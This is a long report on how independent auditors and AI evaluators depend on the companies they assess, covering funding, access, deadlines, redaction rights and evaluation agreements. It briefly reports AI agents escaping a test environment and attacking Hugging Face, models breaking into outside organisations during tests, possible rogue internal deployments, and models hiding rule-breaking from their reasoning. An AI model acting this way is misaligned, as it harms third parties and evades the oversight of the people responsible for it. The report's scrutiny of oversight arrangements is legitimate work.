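Before Local Law 144, a few companies paid for audits that no law required. In 2020, pymetrics, a startup whose games help employers screen applicants, hired researchers at Northeastern University to check its fairness testing. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe the contract in unusual detail. It included several protections for the auditors:

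- The company paid through a grant to the university, and the money arrived before the auditors delivered their findings.
- The auditors did not tell the company which tests they planned to run.
- Confidentiality covered only source code, data and internal manuals, so the auditors could publish unfavourable results.
- The company had 30 days to fix a problem before the auditors discussed it publicly.
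- The company could review drafts, but the auditors had the final say.

The auditors also published the contract and the budget, so readers could check how much the auditors depended on pymetrics. This is rarely possible with a commercial audit.

Because pymetrics paid in advance, it could not withhold the fee if it disliked the results. Advance payment would not have removed the temptation to please pymetrics in the hope of future fees, but the researchers had university jobs and could manage without another contract from the company. A commercial firm with the same contract could still depend more heavily on its client.

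The auditors had access to source code, seven completed client projects, and the full data for one of them. They tried to get a biased model past the fairness checks by feeding the system manipulated data about a client's employees, but failed. They found that nothing in the software stopped a pymetrics data scientist from skipping the checks and releasing an untested model. To prevent this, the company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.

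Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed, but they had agreed in advance to a narrow definition of success. They would not question the company's use of the four-fifths rule or test outcomes for groups defined by both race and sex, such as Black women. They also did not examine whether the games predict job performance, so a tool could pass the fairness test and still be a poor way to choose staff.

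The auditors could not directly check whether the people in pymetrics' fairness tests were representative of job seekers. They assumed that the company had acted in good faith, and the company itself had drawn the random sample of projects. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics. According to the paper, these four contributed to its background, design and discussion but did not write or change the audit's methods or results.

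HireVue bought a much shallower audit from O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA). According to Engler's *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, published by Brookings, ORCAA only reviewed the documentation for one assessment and interviewed staff and outside stakeholders. It did not analyse HireVue's data independently or test its models. From the documents, ORCAA found that the assessment met the legal standard for non-discrimination.

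Engler accuses HireVue, not its auditor ORCAA, of misrepresenting the audit in a press release and of making readers accept a non-disclosure agreement before they could see the audit itself. By Engler's own account, ORCAA acknowledged in the audit that its work did not represent HireVue's models as a whole or cover the types most likely to be biased. An auditor can state the limits of its work clearly and still have little influence over how the client advertises it.

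Engler also points out that academics with other sources of income did the more thorough audit, and a company that depended directly on client fees did the less thorough one. Two cases are far too few to show that such dependence weakens audits, though they are consistent with it. HireVue may have asked for a smaller audit, and pymetrics may have been unusually willing to open its systems. The narrow scope of ORCAA's audit is enough to explain its mild findings, even if ORCAA was not lenient.

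### Yearly audits under the EU Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, such as assessing and reducing the risks its service creates for society. For each duty, the auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative opinion.

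The independence rules go much further than New York's. The auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. In the 12 months before the audit, the auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the matters being audited, and it must promise not to sell any for 12 months afterwards. It also cannot audit the same company for more than ten years in a row.

These rules leave much of the financial incentive in place. The ban on other services applies only to matters related to the audit, so an accounting firm could still advise a platform on tax. The ten-year limit also makes little difference early in the relationship. The auditor in the earlier example earns $1 million a year from one client. The nine audits that could follow the first are worth about $4.3 million to it, compared with $5 million without the limit.

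In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) examine the auditing provisions of the Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act, along with the industry likely to carry out the audits. They warn that the habits and business strategies of traditional audit firms could undermine both laws. They think these firms could replace ambitious technical methods with standard procedures, or let those methods get lost among subcontractors, competing business lines and tight deadlines.

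A large firm that audits many companies has good commercial reasons to use one standard checklist. This would weaken audits even if no auditor intended to favour its client. For example, the firm could confirm that a platform wrote a risk assessment on time without testing whether the platform's recommendation algorithm steers teenagers towards harmful videos. The report might then be mild because the auditor chose a shallow method, although the law allows a deeper one.

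The paper appeared before the platforms had published their first audit reports, so it offers a prediction about the market rather than a finding about how auditors behaved. It also raises concerns beyond dependence on fees, because a non-profit or publicly funded auditor could adopt the same checklist if it had too little time or too few technical staff.

The three explanations for a mild report carry different weight under the EU law than in New York. A narrow legal scope is a weaker explanation, because the audit covers a long list of duties instead of a few ratios. Poor data is also a weaker explanation, because the platform must give its auditor access to all relevant data and premises. But the duties are vague, and reasonable people can disagree about whether a platform has done enough to reduce a risk to public debate or young people's mental health. Auditors therefore have more room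 for judgement, and so for leniency, than they do with an impact ratio.

The European Commission can investigate the largest platforms itself, which provides a partial check on their auditors. If it finds a violation that already existed when an auditor gave a positive opinion on the same duty, the auditor probably missed something or applied a weaker standard, though that alone would not prove collusion.

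## How much do evaluators of frontier models depend on the developers?

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to hire an auditor and give it access to their data. No law requires AI developers to do the same for their frontier models. The EU's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but does not require it, NPR reports. The developer therefore decides whether to have an outside evaluation, who carries it out, what the evaluator can see, how long the evaluator has, and whether the same evaluator evaluates the next model.

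Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that developers "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. He has a stake because in January 2026 he joined the board of Apollo Research, which negotiates with these developers. But the evaluators' disclosures mostly support his claim.

### How the main evaluators earn their money

Seven of the best-known evaluators range from a charity that refuses developers' money to a division of a global consulting firm that Anthropic pays directly.

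| Evaluator | Legal form | Main sources of money | Ties to developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Non-profit | Donations and a small EU contract | Refuses payment but uses developers' models for free |
| Transluce | Non-profit | Grants and donations | Has an agreement to work inside OpenAI |
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation | Investors and some philanthropy | Develops monitoring tools that leading AI companies may buy |
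| Goodfire | Public benefit corporation | Investors, including Anthropic | Has an agreement to work inside OpenAI, which considered buying it |
| Irregular | Private company | Investors and clients | Tests models for developers, including OpenAI |
| Vals AI | Private company | Investors and clients | Developers pay for its evaluations |
| Faculty | Part of Accenture, a listed company | Accenture's clients | Anthropic pays for its evaluation and runs a joint business group with Accenture |

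A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company that commits itself to a stated public purpose. Unlike a charity, it can sell shares to investors.

METR has the strictest funding rules. It says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and turns down donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. Its donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it earns a little from advising the European AI Office.

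METR has to turn down compensation because developers offer it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company offers all its outside assessors direct payment, free use of its models or both, and that some decline. It also says that payment never depends on the results. This protects an evaluator's fee for the current job, but OpenAI still chooses whom to hire in future.

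Apollo Research began as a non-profit project with philanthropic money, including a grant from Open Philanthropy (*Apollo Research — Startup Funding*). In January 2026, it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation because it could not meet the demand for its work as a non-profit (Apollo Research, 2026). It raised money from investors led by the venture firm 50Y and set up a team to build tools that monitor AI agents. It planned to offer these first to companies at the frontier of developing or using agents.

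Apollo may therefore end up selling software to the companies whose models it evaluates. A harsh report could then lose it a customer, but a general finding that AI agents deceive their users would make monitoring tools easier to sell. Apollo has reserved one of its three board seats, held by Kokotajlo, for a director who can put the mission ahead of other considerations. That director can raise concerns, but the other two can outvote him.

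Goodfire announced in April 2025 that Anthropic had joined a $50 million investment in the company, and Goodfire has since agreed to work inside OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. Zvi relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined the offer. An evaluator that hopes for such an offer has far more to lose than a fee, though Goodfire's refusal suggests it had other priorities. Goodfire's findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Zvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

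Accenture owns Faculty, which leads the evaluation at Anthropic. Anthropic and Accenture announced a partnership in December 2025 and already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide. NPR describes its purpose as promoting businesses' use of Anthropic's tools. Accenture therefore earns more if companies trust Claude, even if Anthropic never threatens to hire another evaluator. The evaluation fee is probably the smaller part of the conflict of interest, as the audit fee was for Arthur Andersen, which also sold Enron other services. When NPR asked about the conflict, Accenture pointed to press releases that did not mention it, and Anthropic did not respond.

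A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Such a rule would also help smaller evaluators compete with Accenture, which gives them a commercial interest in it, but that does not make the argument wrong.

### What METR still needs after refusing fees

METR's investigation of an incident at OpenAI shows that the fee may matter little. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR to examine what had happened (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation. Wijk and Cotra work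 for METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, worked on the investigation under a contract with METR.

The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at roughly $400,000. That is less than 1% of METR's $71 million in new donor commitments, so METR could have paid for it. Even 20 investigations of that size in a year would have cost $8 million. But OpenAI also let the investigators query its models at an unusually high rate, which an ordinary customer can't simply buy. The higher rate helped them get through more than a thousand very long transcripts in time.

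The investigators could not have paid to enter OpenAI's building either, and each visit required the company's invitation. The first visit lasted two days. OpenAI invited them back twice, for two days each time, after their draft reports raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it. This is a good sign, because OpenAI responded to criticism by giving the investigators more evidence rather than shutting them out.

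OpenAI also set the period they could investigate, from 26 June to 13 July. Earlier incidents during training fell outside it, as did OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI may have had a practical reason for these limits, since it was still working out what had happened, but the outside investigators could not establish whether it had missed earlier warnings.

The investigators admit that the need for access influenced how they wrote the report. They worried that their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that concern affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their conclusions.

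If outside investigations make AI safer, an evaluator has an unselfish reason to keep developers willing to host them. A non-profit that believes its access could help prevent a disaster may value that access more than a commercial auditor values a contract. Refusing fees removes the financial motive to go easy on a developer, but not the motive to keep access.

METR faced a similar problem in a larger project. From February to March 2026, it studied whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start to run on their own without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and a great deal of unpublished information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) discloses several concessions that it made in return:

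- Any company could withdraw, without public notice, until it had approved the use of its unpublished information.
- METR tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety.
- METR set a fairly high bar for objecting when a company wanted to remove something.
- In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

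The companies' right to leave quietly makes the result harder to interpret. If a fifth company had joined, seen a worrying draft and left, the published report could have looked the same. Nothing suggests that this happened, but readers cannot rule it out. Avoiding comparisons between developers also gives up one of the main advantages of working with several of them.

METR attributes the silent exit and some of its smaller judgement calls to its need for strong working relationships with companies. It also considers the project an improvement on earlier ones because no company could veto the whole report.

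An evaluator with inside access may still have to trust much of what the developer shows it. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR assessed Anthropic's arguments about the risk of sabotage by its models, using drafts and other material that Anthropic supplied. METR conceded that its practices at the time would not have held up against a developer trying to game the review. An honest evaluator can therefore write a mild report because the developer withheld something, which is deception by the developer rather than collusion.

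### Staff with ties to developers

METR also competes with developers for staff. Its founder, Barnes, explains in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR has to follow the latest safety research closely to judge developers' increasingly complex arguments, so it needs to hire people who might otherwise work at a frontier developer. Its staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*.

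The same article reports that David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has publicly questioned METR's links to people and investors connected with Anthropic. Sacks is a venture capitalist who had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering in 2025, so he is not a neutral critic. The links are real and are evidence of a shared background, but they do not show that METR changed a finding.

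### Did a critical review cost METR its access?

The best evidence against the fear of retaliation comes from METR's dealings with Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI systems automating AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model, and METR objected to the sample size, the wording and the coarseness of the questions. METR also thought Anthropic's argument left out a way in which AI could speed up research considerably.

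Anthropic kept working with METR. METR lists a test of Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, and then reviews of two sections of Anthropic's next risk report in October and November. In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers nearly the same access as its own employees, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

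This is a single case, and METR may be better protected than most. Many people follow its work, so a developer that dropped it after a critical review would attract attention. METR also criticised the quality of an argument, which harms a developer less than a finding that forces it to delay a product. A much harder test would be whether a developer kept working with a little-known evaluator that had found a reason to delay a launch.

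METR also has few other developers to work with if it falls out with one. From October 2025 to early November 2026, its log lists ten reviews or tests that each covered a single developer's models, safety measures or arguments, seven for Anthropic and three for OpenAI. If METR lost either company, it would lose no fees, but a large part of its work on unreleased systems would end.

### Too little time to find problems

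Developers also control how much time evaluators have. When OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, METR wrote that it had evaluated o3 in a relatively short period, using only simple software to let the model act as an agent, and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores. The Financial Times reported the same month that OpenAI had given some staff and outside groups days for safety tests that had once taken months.

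In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI wrote that outside assessors had received early versions of o3 as well as the final release candidates. This doesn't contradict METR, because an evaluator can receive several versions of a model and still have too little time to test them.

Some evaluators still get little time to test a model before its release. NPR reports that the biology evaluator SecureBio agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days and narrowed its assessment to fit, but then got only four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

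A short deadline makes reports milder even if everyone is honest. Suppose an evaluator has a 10% chance each day of finding a way to make a model help with a dangerous task. Its chance of finding one is 34% in four days (1 − 0.9⁴) and 88% in 20 days. The developer therefore gets a better-looking result just by keeping to a tight launch schedule. Developers hurry mainly because of their competitors, so a short deadline is weak evidence that a developer wanted a mild report.

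Giving evaluators more time to test finished models would not solve everything. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that such tests could not have caught problems like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development, and that evaluators therefore need to work inside the developer. Apollo signed an agreement to do that at OpenAI less than two months later, so it benefited from its own recommendation. But the timing of the incident supports its argument, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

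### OpenAI's hidden funding of FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation, created FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, while earlier models had solved around 2%. Epoch disclosed only then, in a revised version of its paper, that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

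Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu later said that the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing its partnership with OpenAI until around the time of the o3 announcement. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role, and he said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and that Epoch was holding back a separate set of problems as a check.

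The secrecy damaged trust in the result, but there is no evidence that Epoch inflated the score. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3 and reported that it solved about 10% of the problems, so it was willing to publish a much lower number than its funder, OpenAI, had announced. The difference doesn't prove that OpenAI's figure was false, because OpenAI may have used more computing power, a different selection of problems and a different version of the model.

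FrontierMath is a clear case of undisclosed dependence. Readers in December 2024 would have treated the score more cautiously if they had known who had paid for the test and who had seen the questions. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more, including $22.7 million from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Such a list helps readers only if an evaluator's contracts let it name everyone who pays it.

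### When Irregular's tests reached real companies

Irregular, formerly called Pattern Labs, tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. It is a venture-backed company whose clients include model developers. OpenAI listed Pattern Labs among the outside organisations it worked with around the release of o3, and later cited Irregular's assessment of GPT-5 as an example of published outside work.

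In 2026, AI models reached the systems of real companies during tests that Irregular ran. The public learned about this kind of incident from the developers. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which its models went beyond the intended boundaries of a test.

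An evaluator in this position may want to stay quiet both to protect its client and to hide its own failure to keep the test contained. Fear for its reputation, which usually encourages an auditor to be honest, would then discourage it from speaking up.

There is no evidence that Irregular gave in to this temptation. A gap of three months or more between a test and its disclosure may only mean that nobody noticed the problem at first. OpenAI also credits its partners with identifying the incidents in its own case, which counts against the idea that they tried to hide them. Outsiders would need to know when the evaluator realised what had happened and when it told the developer to judge how it behaved.

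Tom's Guide reports that METR is now investigating the incidents at Anthropic. A second evaluator is a useful check on the first, but METR also depends on Anthropic for access.

### Has anyone documented collusion?

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have publicly documented an evaluator of frontier models deliberately softening its findings to please a developer. The closest case is METR's omission of unflattering claims from its study of four companies, because METR openly discusses the omission alongside its need for good relations. If METR had good evidence for those claims and dropped them to keep a company's favour, that would be collusion. METR says the claims were weak and not very relevant. The best way to test this would be to check whether METR also dropped equally weak claims that made the companies look good.

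Earlier drafts could help answer that question. METR wrote a private report for each company before it wrote the public one, and the investigators of the Hugging Face attack also gave OpenAI private reports. A regulator or court with the power to demand documents could compare the versions. If a serious finding became milder without any new evidence, messages between the evaluator and the developer might show why. Many changes would be innocent, because developers also correct real mistakes.

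A second evaluator could repeat the test on a saved copy of the same model. A single different result would prove little. An evaluator would look more suspicious if it repeatedly found fewer problems than others did, and only in the models of companies that paid it. Because there are so few frontier models, collecting enough comparable tests could take years.

A complete list of the evaluations each developer had commissioned, including unpublished ones, would show whether developers tend to drop their bluntest evaluators. Such a pattern would be evidence of opinion shopping, but it would not prove that the evaluators they kept had been dishonest.

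Employees might also reveal collusion, if they feel safe enough to speak. OpenAI fired three employees in autumn 2026 for violating its policies on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe it fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputes his account and says it remains committed to working closely with independent safety organisations.

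## Who decides what an outside evaluator may publish?

The developer may have a redaction right, a contractual power to remove material from the evaluator's report before publication. This can keep the public from learning about a serious problem, even if the evaluator found it and described it honestly. Some contracts go further and require the developer to approve the whole report.

These rights would matter less if an authority read the full findings. US bank examiners keep most of their findings confidential, but they report to regulators who can order a bank to change. A private evaluator has no such power over an AI developer. Customers, insurers and legislators can respond only to what the evaluator publishes, so an unpublished finding makes a difference only if the developer acts on it.

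Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping some information private. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Both reasons are legitimate, because criminals could use instructions for getting around a model's safeguards, and a rival could copy a training method that took years to develop.

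Facts that a developer considers trade secrets can also bear on risk. Suppose an evaluator discovers that a developer penalised a model in training whenever its chain of thought mentioned breaking a rule. The model may have learned to break rules without mentioning it. The evaluator can't explain this finding without describing part of the training method, which the developer considers a trade secret. A person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and developers told Reuters that such cases can lead to arguments and redactions.

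### Who approved the facts in the Frontier Risk Report

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, shows how one evaluator and four developers handled this question. METR first prepared private reports, and each company then approved the non-public information that METR could disclose. METR wrote the public report after that. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication but did not ask them to approve it. In response to their comments, it made minor edits for accuracy and added some information.

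The companies therefore controlled the non-public facts, but METR was free to publish its own conclusions, including an unwelcome one. It found that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start running without permission on a small scale, but could not have made these "rogue deployments" highly robust against countermeasures.

The companies still had some influence over how persuasive the conclusions were, because they could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a note. Readers have to trust METR's judgement about what mattered, and critics can more easily dismiss a claim when fewer of the examples supporting it are published.

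Earlier arrangements had required METR to submit certain reports for approval, and a similar requirement soon returned. In June 2026, METR (2026) opened its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by disclosing that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post because METR had received sensitive information. Lawyers can check a text for trade secrets, but a communications team also has an interest in protecting the company's image. The disclosure does not show that the team asked for a milder report, and it let readers take the condition into account.

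METR has also commented publicly on what a developer removed. In October 2025, METR (2025) compared the full and redacted drafts of an Anthropic risk report and found the redactions justified on balance. METR's critical review of another Anthropic report in May 2026 has two versions. The second, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), takes account of changes that METR expected Anthropic to make, but reaches the same overall conclusion. METR published both versions, each with an appendix explaining how they differ, so outsiders can see how its judgement changed.

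### How OpenAI's review changed the report on the July incident

OpenAI also reviewed the report on its agents' attack on Hugging Face before METR and Redwood Research published it. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed no additional information that was important to their conclusions. But according to Reuters, they edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They also praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them.

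A developer's comments can make a report more accurate, because the developer knows its own systems better than an outside investigator. But the comments can also lead to changes in emphasis and tone that make the report milder without removing any facts. For example, an investigator could move an embarrassing finding from the summary to a later section, or write that a company "had limited visibility" instead of "failed to notice". Readers can't tell whether the edits had this effect without seeing the earlier draft.

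OpenAI set stricter terms for another project that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions. They were still able to reveal that they had found several new vulnerabilities, and said they expected more transparency in future.

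A ban on disclosing redactions can mislead readers more than the redactions do. Suppose 20 of every 100 reports contain a serious finding, and developers remove all 20 findings. They also remove ordinary trade secrets from 8 of the other 80 reports. If evaluators can say which reports were redacted, a reader who knows these rates can work out that 20 of the 28 redacted reports (71%) contained a serious finding and that the other 72 reports did not. If evaluators can't say, the reader can only assume that each report has a 20% chance of missing a serious finding. Disclosure also gives developers a reason to redact less, because readers will suspect that a redaction hides a serious finding.

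### Public promises and private negotiations

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators at AI companies and wrote that they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Within days, OpenAI agreed that outside assessors should have "editorial independence", but it also wanted developers to be able to protect sensitive information.

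In a public letter the same month, evaluators set out their own minimum conditions: independent control of their findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

On 13 October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the negotiations said that both companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October. One person said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

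The companies worried that evaluators' staff could take secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch embedded evaluators at work, and barring those evaluators from working at another company at the same time. Both precautions would make leaks less likely but could weaken the evaluation. Employees may be less frank with a colleague watching. An evaluator restricted to one developer could not compare it with others, and would depend more on that developer for this kind of work.

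Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decided what to publish. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the two sides established a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

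The sources were anonymous, so outsiders cannot check exactly what the companies asked for. But Anthropic confirmed in its reply that it wanted to approve some evaluators' reports, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. OpenAI's description of its standard practice also does not match all of its recent arrangements. In June it had required approval of METR's whole post, and the evaluators in its summer pilot could not independently disclose redactions.

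Reuters also saw a contract under which an evaluator may not publish confidential information without the developer's consent. Technology companies often use such clauses. Their effect depends on what counts as confidential. If the term covers everything an evaluator learns inside the company, the developer can block publication of any new fact, even without a right to approve the text.

### Why OpenAI fired three safety researchers

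Evaluators also need to hear from employees, who often know where the problems are. In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni said he had also worked on the investigation.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He said it gave him no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR had been his job. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he said he believed the real reason was that he had spent months raising concerns about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

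Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He thought the company was implying that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the three researchers wrote in a letter to OpenAI that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

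Wang's account has less to do with evaluators. She wrote that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had needed access to the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove that access afterwards.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that all three researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said in a statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the breach of trust went beyond what they had described in their letter. It denied firing them for raising safety concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) adds OpenAI's claims that the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling of information was not limited to their work with an outside evaluator.

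Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI did not give details of the violations in these statements and METR declined to comment. Both accounts may be partly true, since an employee can remove what he considers sensitive and still share something the company considers secret. Colleagues who do not know what the three did wrong may decide it is safer to tell evaluators less. A report could then be milder even if the developer redacted nothing.

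The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR less than six weeks later.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October, two days after the Reuters report on the negotiations, Anthropic announced the six METR researchers' new access as part of a three-tier system for evaluators. Reuters describes the tiers:

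- At the lowest tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- At the middle tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators can challenge them publicly.
- At the top tier, evaluators have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's. METR is the only one so far.

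METR's team has company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Employees may share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk (the risk that a model acts against people's intentions). The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models' neural networks.

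Anthropic withholds the architecture because METR's staff may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic says it generally tries to share such details after an internal review if they are important enough. METR also keeps the six researchers' work separate from colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. This reduces the risk of leaks while letting METR work with several developers.

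METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to remove information that falls into narrow, predefined categories. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information. These terms are a real improvement on those of OpenAI's summer pilot. How much Anthropic can redact will depend on how it interprets the categories, but METR can warn readers if it thinks the company has redacted too much.

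Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. It concedes that the comparison is imperfect, since banks must let the examiners in, whereas Anthropic invited METR. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer because they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He still preferred the agreement to having none. John Strand, who owns another security company, welcomed it without that reservation.

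The lowest tier gives Anthropic much more control. It includes SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. Starting a new partner on limited terms is reasonable, but Anthropic will decide whether to expand them after seeing what SecureBio wrote, which gives SecureBio a reason to avoid upsetting the company. It is some reassurance that METR reached the top tier after publicly criticising one of Anthropic's risk reports.

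Anthropic gives its other partners, including Accenture, more limited access and publication rights than it gives METR. It also pays Accenture, whereas METR accepts no payment for its assessments. Anthropic's own criteria for a good evaluator include both financial independence and the freedom to publish. In its September announcement of the Accenture partnership, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

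### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

Of the four agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November, Apollo's shows most clearly how far an evaluator's freedom to publish goes. Apollo's team will assess four claims about OpenAI's models:

- Training did not encourage them to subvert their developer's intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- They have not attempted it during internal use.
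- Their reasoning would reveal it if they did.

Apollo will publish two reports on its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it could not assess. Under the terms Zvi quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

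The distinction between confidential and unfavourable information protects Apollo against openly self-serving requests, but it helps less when a fact is both. OpenAI could remove the main evidence for a critical finding as confidential, then dispute the finding because the published evidence is insufficient. Apollo could reply that OpenAI had removed the evidence, but readers would have to decide whom to believe.

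Another term limits what Apollo can publish from conversations with staff. Suppose an engineer says her team switched off a monitoring system for a week. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from system logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

This rule keeps mistakes and rumours out of the report. It also gives OpenAI some control over statements that nobody else can verify. An engineer may worry that a request for confirmation would reveal who had spoken to Apollo, especially after the dismissals in October.

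The table compares Apollo's terms with those of OpenAI's summer pilot and METR's agreement with Anthropic.

| Term | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and timing | Two people for three weeks in summer 2026 | Six people, announced in October 2026 | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal code and documents | Similar to internal risk assessment teams, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
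| Contact with staff | Some technical staff | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI selects |
| What the evaluator can publish | A broad summary | Assessments of risks, incidents and practices | Two reports |
| What the developer can redact | Sensitive information | Information in narrow, predefined categories | Confidential information, including evidence |
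| Can the evaluator discuss redactions? | Not independently | Yes, without revealing their content | Yes, including their effect on its conclusions |

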